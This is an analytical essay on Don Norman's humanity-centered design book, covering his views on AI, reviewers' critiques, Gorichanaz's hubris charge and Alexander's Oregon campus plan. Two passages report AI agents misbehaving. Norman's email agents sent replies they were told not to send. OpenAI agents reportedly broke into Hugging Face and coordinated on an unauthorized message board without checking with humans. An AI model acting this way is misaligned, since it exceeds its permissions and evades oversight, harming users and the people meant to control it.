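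But somebody still has to choose, and an insurer that pays for appointments may prefer the bolder version. In chapter 35, Norman has social scientists "assist the technologists", but he gives them no power to stop a release and names nobody outside the company to check that the team listened. This is a serious omission because he writes that technologists and designers push social issues aside in the rush to deliver, and a social scientist on the team would face the same deadline and managers.

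On the podcast, Norman came a little closer to calling for enforcement when he said he wanted people to learn to "make illegal or make impossible" whatever is really harmful to civilization. A working law would have to define that harm, specify who tests a technology for it before release, and give someone the authority to block its release.

The AI passage also omits most of what makes the book humanity-centered. Norman asks developers to understand the people their systems will interact with, which is the older, human-centered standard. He does not mention the electricity the machines use or the mines that supply their parts. He has since raised some of these concerns, cautioning about AI's environmental effects as well as its ethical ones in a December interview, Singapore Polytechnic's *Design legend Don Norman on how compassion and humanity-centred designs can shape* (2025).

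### Calculators and intelligence amplification

Norman responds to the worry that AI will erode human skills with the example of the calculator. Schools once feared that calculators would make pupils forget arithmetic. Children still learn it, and then they and most adults use calculators. Norman, who says he makes errors in arithmetic, uses one too.

He also remembers a course on rocket design at MIT where one homework problem could take a week. The students understood the problem, but a slip in one of the many calculations spoiled everything after it. A student with a computer could now finish in 30 minutes. Engineers still have to write the equations and judge the answers, but now have more time for both.

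Norman takes the term "intelligence amplification" from the journalist John Markoff, who prefers it to artificial intelligence. It means using machines to extend what people can do. People would do the activities they want to do and leave the dull, dangerous and dirty tasks, the "three D's", to machines.

The calculator is a favorable example because its answers are right, so an engineer has to check the equation but not the multiplication. Norman told the podcast that generative AI makes things up all the time, including web addresses that don't exist, and his advice was to "trust but verify". When he asked Microsoft Word to shorten a graduation speech, he noticed that it had cut things he thought important and could decide what to put back, because he had written the speech. A reader who asks about an unfamiliar disease doesn't have the knowledge to check the answer this way.

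A generative model can also propose the equations and interpret the results, the two jobs Norman reserves for the engineer. Guest (2026), in *What Does ‘Human-Centred AI’ Mean?*, distinguishes tools that enhance human mental work, tools that replace it neutrally, and tools that displace it, which Guest considers harmful. We cannot infer from the calculator's good record which of these effects a given AI system will have.

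Whether a task is dull also depends on whose job it is. A radiologist friend of Norman's said "thank goodness" at the thought of AI reading scans, because he would rather be with patients. A clerk whose whole job is data entry may have nothing better to go back to. Norman acknowledges this problem in the case of the weavers of the Industrial Revolution. They lost their jobs, and the new looms needed only caretakers, so people became assistants to the machines. Cheap cloth was a huge benefit to society, but many of the people harmed by the change did not share in it.

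### Whether a person with AI does better than either alone

In the 2018 essay, Norman wrote that people and technology together "can be" smarter and more creative than either alone. By 2023 he had dropped the qualifier, telling McKinsey that a person plus generative AI "is far better than either the device alone or the person alone."

The claim that people and AI do better together than either does alone is wrong as a general rule. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination usually beat people alone, but on average it did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two. The losses came in tasks where people made decisions. Results were better when people created something, such as text or images, though far fewer experiments covered this.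 Adding AI helped when people alone were better than the AI, but adding people made the results worse when the AI alone was better.

Having a person check an AI's answers improves the results only if the person corrects more answers than they spoil. Suppose an AI answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and a person working alone answers 80. If the person sees the AI's answers and overrules 16 of them, correcting 4 mistakes and spoiling 12 right answers, the pair scores 82, which is better than the person alone but worse than the AI.

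Goh and colleagues (2024) found much the same pattern in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a study of 50 doctors working on difficult cases. The median score was 76 percent for doctors with access to GPT-4 and 74 percent for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without access.

Norman was talking mostly about design, where the evidence supports him better. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025) reports on an experiment in which 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble worked on new product ideas. One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. But the experiment had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it supports only the half of Norman's claim that compares people with AI to people without it.

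Norman could fairly reply that a test with set questions leaves out the person's main contribution, which is deciding what to ask for. There are also other reasons to keep a person involved, such as having someone to hold responsible, but these are separate from getting better results. As models improve, a human partner will lower the score on more tasks.

### How long new technology takes

Norman prefers forecasting to predicting. A forecaster considers several possible futures to be ready for any of them. But he is confident about the pace of change, writing that the time from a breakthrough to a useful, reliable and affordable product "is measured in decades", and that people can easily take another decade to absorb the product into everyday life.

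Whether generative AI took decades to arrive depends on the starting point. Researchers were training neural networks in the 1980s, but Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, only in 2017, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Norman plainly underestimated how fast the technology would spread after that. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025, less than three years after the release. Use of AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, is also growing. UX Tigers' *UX Roundup for June 29, 2026* (2026), a newsletter by Norman's business partner Jakob Nielsen, reports "explosive growth" in their use by people who are not software developers.

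A story Norman told on the podcast helps explain the difference. Apple brought out one of the first consumer digital cameras while he was there, and it failed three times. Buyers had no good way to print a picture, and their modems sent about ten characters a second. Digital cameras changed the world 15 to 20 years later. People who tried ChatGPT already had the phones and internet connections they needed.

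The forecast may still hold for reliability and for the full effect on work. Norman thinks companies that dismiss half their staff because of AI are fooling themselves. But he also counts on those decades to give people time to adjust, and it would be risky to plan on having them.

### Norman's view of AI from 2024 to 2026

In the 2024 podcast, Norman described AI as an assistant with no understanding, and himself as "still in charge". He also defended ElliQ, a talking device for lonely older people whose maker he had advised. It reminds them to take their pills and offers to call their daughter. His friend Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, objects that nobody can have a real relationship with a machine. Norman replied that some people have no alternative, and that the device is better than nothing. This is reasonable for people who would otherwise have no company, but a care home that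 buys the device might then hire fewer staff.

Norman went further in *Imagination Power*, an interview Imminent published in March 2026. He said that AIs "are not tools" but collaborators, and that they will sometimes replace people. The first claim is not entirely new, because chapter 35 of the book already quotes the US National Academies on treating AI as a teammate. The second is a concession, because he had written that the aim should be "not to replace" people. He also wanted to stop the "mad rush" to build bigger systems, though he still expected them to take decades to reach their full potential.

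In a July essay in *Beyond Human Categories*, Norman argues that AI is a new category of being, and that it makes no sense to ask whether it thinks, feels or has morals, since scientists can't explain these things even in people. In March he had called it "a machine that thinks" and said it had no emotions. On either view, a developer can still test whether a system does what people tell it to do, which is the subject of Norman's example in the essay.

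He had built a set of agents to sort and summarize his email and to draft replies, with instructions not to send them. The agents sent the replies anyway, and agreed to things he didn't want to do. His friends wrote back that the replies didn't sound like him, and he shut the agents down.

This doesn't seem to be unintelligent use, since his instruction was clear. He could have withheld the agent's permission to send, but failing to do so was an easy and foreseeable mistake, which by his own rule about human error is a fault in the design. *The Design of Everyday Things* had already described the remedy, a forcing function, which makes the wrong action impossible, as when a microwave oven stops once someone opens the door. An agent that can save drafts but not send them can't accept an invitation, however badly it follows instructions.

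Something similar happened on a much larger scale in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. People later discovered that swarms of agents inside OpenAI had been coordinating on a message board nobody had authorized. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, repeats the journalist Ezra Klein's observation that none of them checked with a human. One can still call this unintelligent use, in the broad sense that OpenAI failed to contain its agents. But the gorilla comparison fits poorly, because a gorilla leaves a well-behaved visitor alone, while these agents did things nobody had asked for.

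Norman has kept much of his earlier position. He still wants people and machines to work together and tells readers to check every source, but his view on control has changed. In the book, he expected developers to ensure "that people are in control". In July 2026, he asked whether people will control what agents do and answered "maybe", at least for the beginning.

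## How reviewers and critics received the book

Most reviewers wrote in 2023 and 2024, before Norman began to doubt that people would control AI agents. They focused on his larger claim that design can help repair the world.

### Endorsements and reviews

The warmest praise comes from the four endorsements on the book's cover, which Norman's website reprints. Anne Asensio, a design executive at the software company Dassault Systèmes, calls the book essential, and Srini Srinivasan, a past president of the World Design Organization, calls it a classic. Publishers collect endorsements to sell books, so they are weak evidence of quality. Asensio also belongs to a circular design group at the Ellen MacArthur Foundation, and Norman adopts the foundation's remedy. Leyla Acaroglu, who runs a sustainable design firm, welcomes Norman for "joining the movement" for responsible design, which implies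 that other people started it.

Excerpts from real reviews also need care. Penguin Random House quotes four sentences in which Library Journal's reviewer summarises Norman's optimism about design, but stops just before a sentence that begins with "However". The reviewer goes on to call Norman's advice mostly "good but paper-thin intentions", complains that his best proposals are scattered across a meandering text, and recommends the book to very patient readers.

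The publisher also quotes a review in the magazine *Worth* that called the book a brave attempt to widen the responsibilities of design. The reviewer admired Norman's range and his willingness to ask new questions about his own first principles. The full review, which Norman himself has posted, is more ambivalent. The reviewer finds Norman's older methods quaint compared with the planetary distress they helped to cause, and ends by warning that if Norman is wrong, people will have designed their own "effortless catastrophe".

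Other favorable reviews were milder. The lines quoted from *Nature* mention Norman's experience in engineering, psychology, computer science and design, and summarize his case for putting quality of life before money, but don't evaluate it. *CHOICE*, which reviews books for academic libraries, recommended the book to advanced undergraduates, graduate students and professionals. The Association of Registered Graphic Designers liked its optimism and how Norman uncovers biases in calendars and scientific measurement.

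Shete's *Book Review* (2023), written for the Design Research Society, is much more enthusiastic. Shete, a user experience designer, praises Norman for moving easily between large ideas and practical detail, and admires his discussion of AI and his plan to teach design in many fields outside design schools. Shete's examples of practical detail include designing with communities, building more varied teams and putting users' needs before style. The advice is sound but fairly general. A manager who agrees that the team should be more varied still doesn't know whom to hire or how to handle disagreements between new and old members.

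Even Shete grants that the principles could seem too idealistic where companies and politicians have interests to protect, and wants more on how to apply them in industries and governments that resist them.

### Too little on what to do

Anirudh Dhebar made that complaint at length in *Design for a “Mess”* (2024), a review for the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*. Dhebar had admired *The Design of Everyday Things* thirty years earlier, and he found the new book's diagnosis convincing. But he still wanted to know exactly how design should change, beyond the obvious, and how anyone would bring those changes about when the present systems are hard to understand and powerful interests hold them in place. He also asked who would clean up the waste from past consumption. It "nagged" at him that the diagnosis would be just as true if Norman had never mentioned design.

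Library Journal's reviewer supports this last worry by pointing to Norman's definition of design as "any deliberate decision to modify the way some activity is done". By that definition, a parliament is designing when it raises fuel tax, and so is a commuter who decides to cycle to work. The claim that design can repair the world then means only that deliberate decisions can repair it, which few people would dispute but which gives designers nothing to act on.

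Brian Clegg (2023), a science writer who gave the book three stars on a popular science blog, also felt it lacked clear guidance based on design. He thought the book itself was badly designed because it was repetitive, short on detail and still on its introduction at page 56. Norman does call the whole first part an introduction, although it also contains his argument about artificiality. Clegg also noticed a few slips in the science, including two that don't damage Norman's argument. Norman seems to say that tides are higher because the Moon is full, when both happen because the Sun, Earth and Moon are in line. He also lists hydrogen as a source of power like wind, but making it takes energy from another source.

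Clegg also disputes one of Norman's calendar examples, the four seasons, which Norman treats as an arbitrary product of astronomy. Clegg replies that in Britain the weather and the behavior of nature divide the year into four quite clearly. Both could be right, since four seasons may fit London better than San Diego.

The book offers more than these reviews suggest. Norman recommends repairable products, dashboards, modular treaty votes, and helping communities instead of prescribing to them. He also recommends heat pumps and buildings cooled by natural ventilation.

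This only partly answers Dhebar's first question. Architects already know about ventilation, and the voting proposal, though specific and unusual, is a job for diplomats. The instruction to help communities would change a designer's work most, but designers need to know who pays for the help and what to do when the community is divided. The page numbers in the table of contents give the critics some support. The longest chapter, at about 16 pages, covers measures and dashboards, while "Incremental Modular Design", which presents Norman's method for getting large things done, has about four.

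His answer to the second question is that citizens should mobilise and put public pressure on organisations to change. He expects change to come mainly from organisations rather than individuals, and thinks that each government or company that changes will make it harder for the rest to hold out. This is a reasonable account of how some reforms have happened, but competition can also discourage change, because a company that keeps selling cheap disposable goods may take customers from the ones that changed.

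Norman would reject part of what Dhebar asks for. Dhebar wants comprehensive prescriptions and treats muddling through as a fallback for when there are none. Norman prescribes muddling through because he thinks comprehensive plans usually fail. He is entitled to refuse to write such a plan, but small projects also need details such as a budget, a first task and somebody in charge. His critics looked for that sort of detail and didn't find it.

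### The missing Rosling

Clegg also complains that Norman ignores *Factfulness* (2018), in which the Swedish physician Hans Rosling argued that most people think the world is worse off than the statistics show. Norman and Rosling both wanted better ways of presenting data than a single figure such as GDP, and Clegg thinks Rosling's examples were better.

The more awkward omission is Rosling's main finding that people in most countries live longer than they did fifty years ago and a much smaller share of them are extremely poor. This complicates the claim that the world is a mess. Norman could accept this finding, since a fall in child deaths does not cool the climate, and Rosling also worried about the climate.

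Still, Rosling's habit of comparing figures over time would have improved Norman's dashboards. In the earlier invented example, 70 percent of children in Arden had basic reading and mathematics, against 88 percent in Brill, so Arden's schools looked like a problem. But suppose the figures twenty years ago were 40 percent in Arden and 90 percent in Brill. Arden's schools would then be improving quickly, and a minister who saw only the current figures might scrap the policy that was working.

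### Why not Earth-centered?

Dhebar also wonders why Norman stopped at humanity instead of calling for Earth-centered design, which would include biodiversity and the planet's limited resources. Norman had already included them in writing. In *Overview of the DBW book*, he says that humanity "means all living things", together with the world's ecosystems. In chapter 22, he considers other names, such as life-centered and planetary-centered design, and concludes that they all stand for the same thing and that no single word could describe such a complex approach.

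The dispute is therefore partly about the name, but a misleading name is a fault by Norman's own standards. He made his reputation by writing about doors with pull handles that people have to push, and he blamed the doors for people's mistakes. If a careful reader can finish the book believing that "humanity" leaves out the planet, the word misleads in much the same way as the handle. Norman has changed a name for his readers' sake before. Dhebar recalls that *The Design of Everyday Things* was first published as *The Psychology of Everyday Things*.

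A better name would not settle everything, though. Norman writes in chapter 6 that his focus is on the human side and that whatever people do should "prioritize the impact on people". In *Reflections on the Usefulness and Limitations of Tools for Life-Centred Design*, Tomitsch, Clasen and colleagues (2024) say their approach moves humans out of the center. In the earlier dam example, Norman's priority favors the town over the fish, while a life-centered designer might refuse to build the dam.

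### Gorichanaz and the charge of hubris

Tim Gorichanaz of Drexel University went further than the reviewers in *Toward Humanity-Centered Design without Hubris* (2024), a short paper for the human-computer interaction conference CHI. He shares Norman's aims but calls current accounts of humanity-centered design incoherent, and he sets out four tensions, using Norman as his main example.

Gorichanaz first questions whether design can be both universal and local. Climate, history and language differ too much from place to place for one design to suit everybody, but he thinks Norman uses "humanity" to mean the whole human race rather than kindness, which suggests that one design could. He admits that Norman calls for local solutions, but concludes that designing for everyone and designing locally may be impossible to reconcile. They are easier to reconcile than he thinks. A town that builds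 a sewage plant should consider everyone downstream, but the towns downstream don't need the same plant. Mass-produced goods are a harder case, since a phone company sells one design to millions of people in very different places.

Gorichanaz also sees a conflict between revolution and small steps, but largely resolves it by quoting Norman's view that many small, flexible projects can address large issues. Norman complains that institutions find it easier to fund big projects than small ones, which is an obstacle to his method but doesn't contradict it. He still needs a reason to believe that the small steps will add up. A thousand excellent repair shops, for example, wouldn't change manufacturers' incentives, yet Norman wants everyone to rethink the basic premises of their lives.

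Gorichanaz connects Norman with longtermism, the view that people today have a moral obligation to improve humanity's distant future. He cites the philosopher William MacAskill, who argues that if humanity lasts a million years, like an average mammal species, well over 99 percent of all people will live in the future. Gorichanaz objects that those future people are hypothetical, unlike people alive today. This is a better objection to MacAskill than to Norman, who writes about damage that appears after years or decades. Such damage can affect people who are already alive, such as a five-year-old who will be 45 in 2066.

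A narrower version of the objection does apply to Norman. He expects sacrifice, but in his summary of the book he doesn't say how much of it should fall on people who are already poor. He and Gorichanaz agree that designs can become dangerously hard to change. Gorichanaz's example is the smartphone, which is nearly always a flat slab without a physical keyboard.

Finally, Gorichanaz argues that participation by everyone is impossible. He takes Norman to be inviting entire populations and ecosystems into the design process, including people not yet born. Most of them can't speak for themselves, and nobody could turn billions of opinions into one design. But Norman doesn't ask for this. He asks designers to focus on the whole ecosystem (principle 2) and to design with "the community" (principle 5). A town council, for example, can work with residents on a design that also protects the local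 river. Gorichanaz anticipates this objection and answers that with fewer participants, designers are back to ordinary human-centered design. That isn't so, because under principle 2 they would still have to consider the river.

A related problem is that people who take part have less reason to care about people who don't. If an upstream village designs its own irrigation channel with every household's approval, and the next village loses a third of its water, the project satisfies principle 5 but violates principle 2. Somebody has to speak for the second village. Its residents can at least be consulted, but fish can't, and *AI-Generated 3D Environments as Speculative Mediators in More-Than-Human Design* (2026) finds that researchers who design with animals or urban ecosystems in mind all face limits on what people can know about them.

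Gorichanaz sensibly answers that people may know little about what wild rice needs beyond nourishment, but knowing that it needs nourishment is enough to justify protecting its habitat, as a lawsuit in Minnesota tried to do. Norman could adopt this answer without changing his principles.

Gorichanaz traces all four tensions to hubris. He likens the grand ambitions of humanity-centered design to those of Elon Musk and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency exchange founder convicted of fraud. The comparison is unfair to Norman, who tells designers to stop deciding what is good for people. But *Worth*'s reviewer also noticed the tone, writing that Norman's case requires "messianic intervention" by his ideal designer.

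### Alexander's plan for the University of Oregon

Gorichanaz proposes a humbler model, the master plan that the architect Christopher Alexander and his colleagues drew up for the University of Oregon in the early 1970s. Most such plans are maps of what a university intends to build. Drexel's 2012 plan, for example, called for short travel times between related programmes. A year later the university created a new college, which outgrew its space and moved into an office building in 2019. Many of Gorichanaz's students now arrive late because they can't get there in the ten minutes between classes. The plan contained no guidance on what to do when circumstances changed.

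Alexander wrote rules for how the campus should grow, and left the final layout open. Much of his approach has a counterpart in Norman's.

| Alexander's principle | What it meant at Oregon | Nearest idea in Norman |
|---|---|---|
| Organic order | The campus develops from people's needs, without a fixed map | Partial: experts set the goal, but the route stays flexible |
| Participation | Users help to set the direction as well as giving feedback | Principle 5 |
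| Piecemeal growth | Many small projects are better than a few enormous buildings | Incremental modular design |
| Patterns | Shared guidelines, such as giving priority to pedestrians | The five principles, which are much more general |
| Diagnosis | People identify the places that violate a pattern | Dashboards |
| Coordination | Rules for governing the process and amending the patterns | None among the five principles |

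Gorichanaz accuses Norman of hubris, but their views are closer than this suggests. They differ mainly in that Norman has experts set the goal first, while Gorichanaz would leave the form of the solution open. Norman's approach would benefit most from coordination rules like Alexander's, which could help settle disputes between experts and residents.

The Oregon plan, however, is weak evidence. Gorichanaz writes that it guided useful improvements for some years and was clearly much better than a fixed map, but he gives no measurements, and one bad plan in Philadelphia doesn't prove the point. A campus has a single administration that can adopt rules like these, but even so, the university eventually set Alexander's plan aside in favor of other priorities. Dhebar's question of how to bring about change is just as hard for a humble designer to answer.

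### Power and inequality

The Association of Registered Graphic Designers praised Norman for urging readers to consider dismantling systems of power, but the book doesn't explain how to do it. Norman writes in chapter 6 that those in charge often make the rules for their own benefit, yet he leaves out inequality and ways to counter the power of finance, among other subjects.

In *Design and the crisis of collective action*, a newsletter essay, a designer in New Zealand raises a related worry about Norman's online statement of the principles, asking what would stop "powerful interests" from capturing a process based on them and reducing it to "co-design fakeouts". A mining company that had already chosen its site, for example, could invite residents to workshops about the landscaping and truthfully report that it had designed with the community. Principle 5 would prevent this only if the residents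 could refuse the mine, but Norman asks for designs by the community only "as much as possible", which lets the company decide what is possible. The designer also thinks Norman still subtly treats designers as the people who matter most in bringing about change.

Designers often lack the power to apply even the older principles of human-centered design. Gorichanaz (2024), in *Identifying the Barriers to Human-Centered Design in the Workplace*, studied the experiences of 14 user experience professionals in the United States using Q methodology, in which people rank statements and the researcher looks for shared patterns in the rankings. He found five kinds of workplace situation that hinder human-centered design, including "Single-Minded Arrogance" and "Sidestepping Responsibility". They differ in how fast people work and how clear their vision is. The study can show how such failures happen,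 but a sample of 14 is too small to show how common they are. Still, if employers overrule designers who speak up for paying customers, they will presumably be even less receptive to those who speak up for miners or rivers.

### Attempts to put the idea into practice

Nobody appears to have published a test of Norman's five principles as a set. In the workplace study, Gorichanaz repeats the claim that humanity-centered design suffers from internal contradictions, but he doesn't test that claim. The organisers of the 2025 Don Norman Design Award summit promoted the approach for schools, businesses and communities. This is evidence that people are adopting the approach, but it doesn't show whether the approach works.

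A study by Tomitsch and colleagues, who cite Norman among the critics of human-centered design, comes closest to a trial of the book's approach. Four designers, who also wrote the study, spent six one-hour online workshops examining IKEA's Poäng armchair. They mapped the system around the chair, listed the people and other things it affects, traced its materials from source to disposal, and linked its harms to human behavior. Through the exercise, they noticed connections they might have missed. For example, advertising the chair as a bestseller raises sales, which means extracting more raw materials, and the local council has to collect the chair when somebody throws it out.

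But the system map quickly grew complicated, and without a clear boundary the designers struggled to know where to stop. Anyone who follows Norman's principles 2 and 3 will have the same trouble, since everything connects to something else. The designers also lacked knowledge that manufacturers and distributors would have had. One designer pointed out that a team wouldn't know it needed to talk to a logger until it had drawn the map. This suggests that a practical way to apply Norman's principles is to trace whom a product affects first and then invite those people to take part.

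The study can't show whether any of this leads to better products. The participants already taught or wrote about design, one had invented one of the tools, and no loggers or council workers took part. Nobody built a new chair, and no second team used human-centered design for comparison. Researchers could test this properly by giving several teams the same chair to redesign, with half working from the four old principles and half from Norman's five. Outside assessors who didn't know which principles each team had used could then compare how long the new chairs lasted, what they were made of and how easily an owner could repair them.
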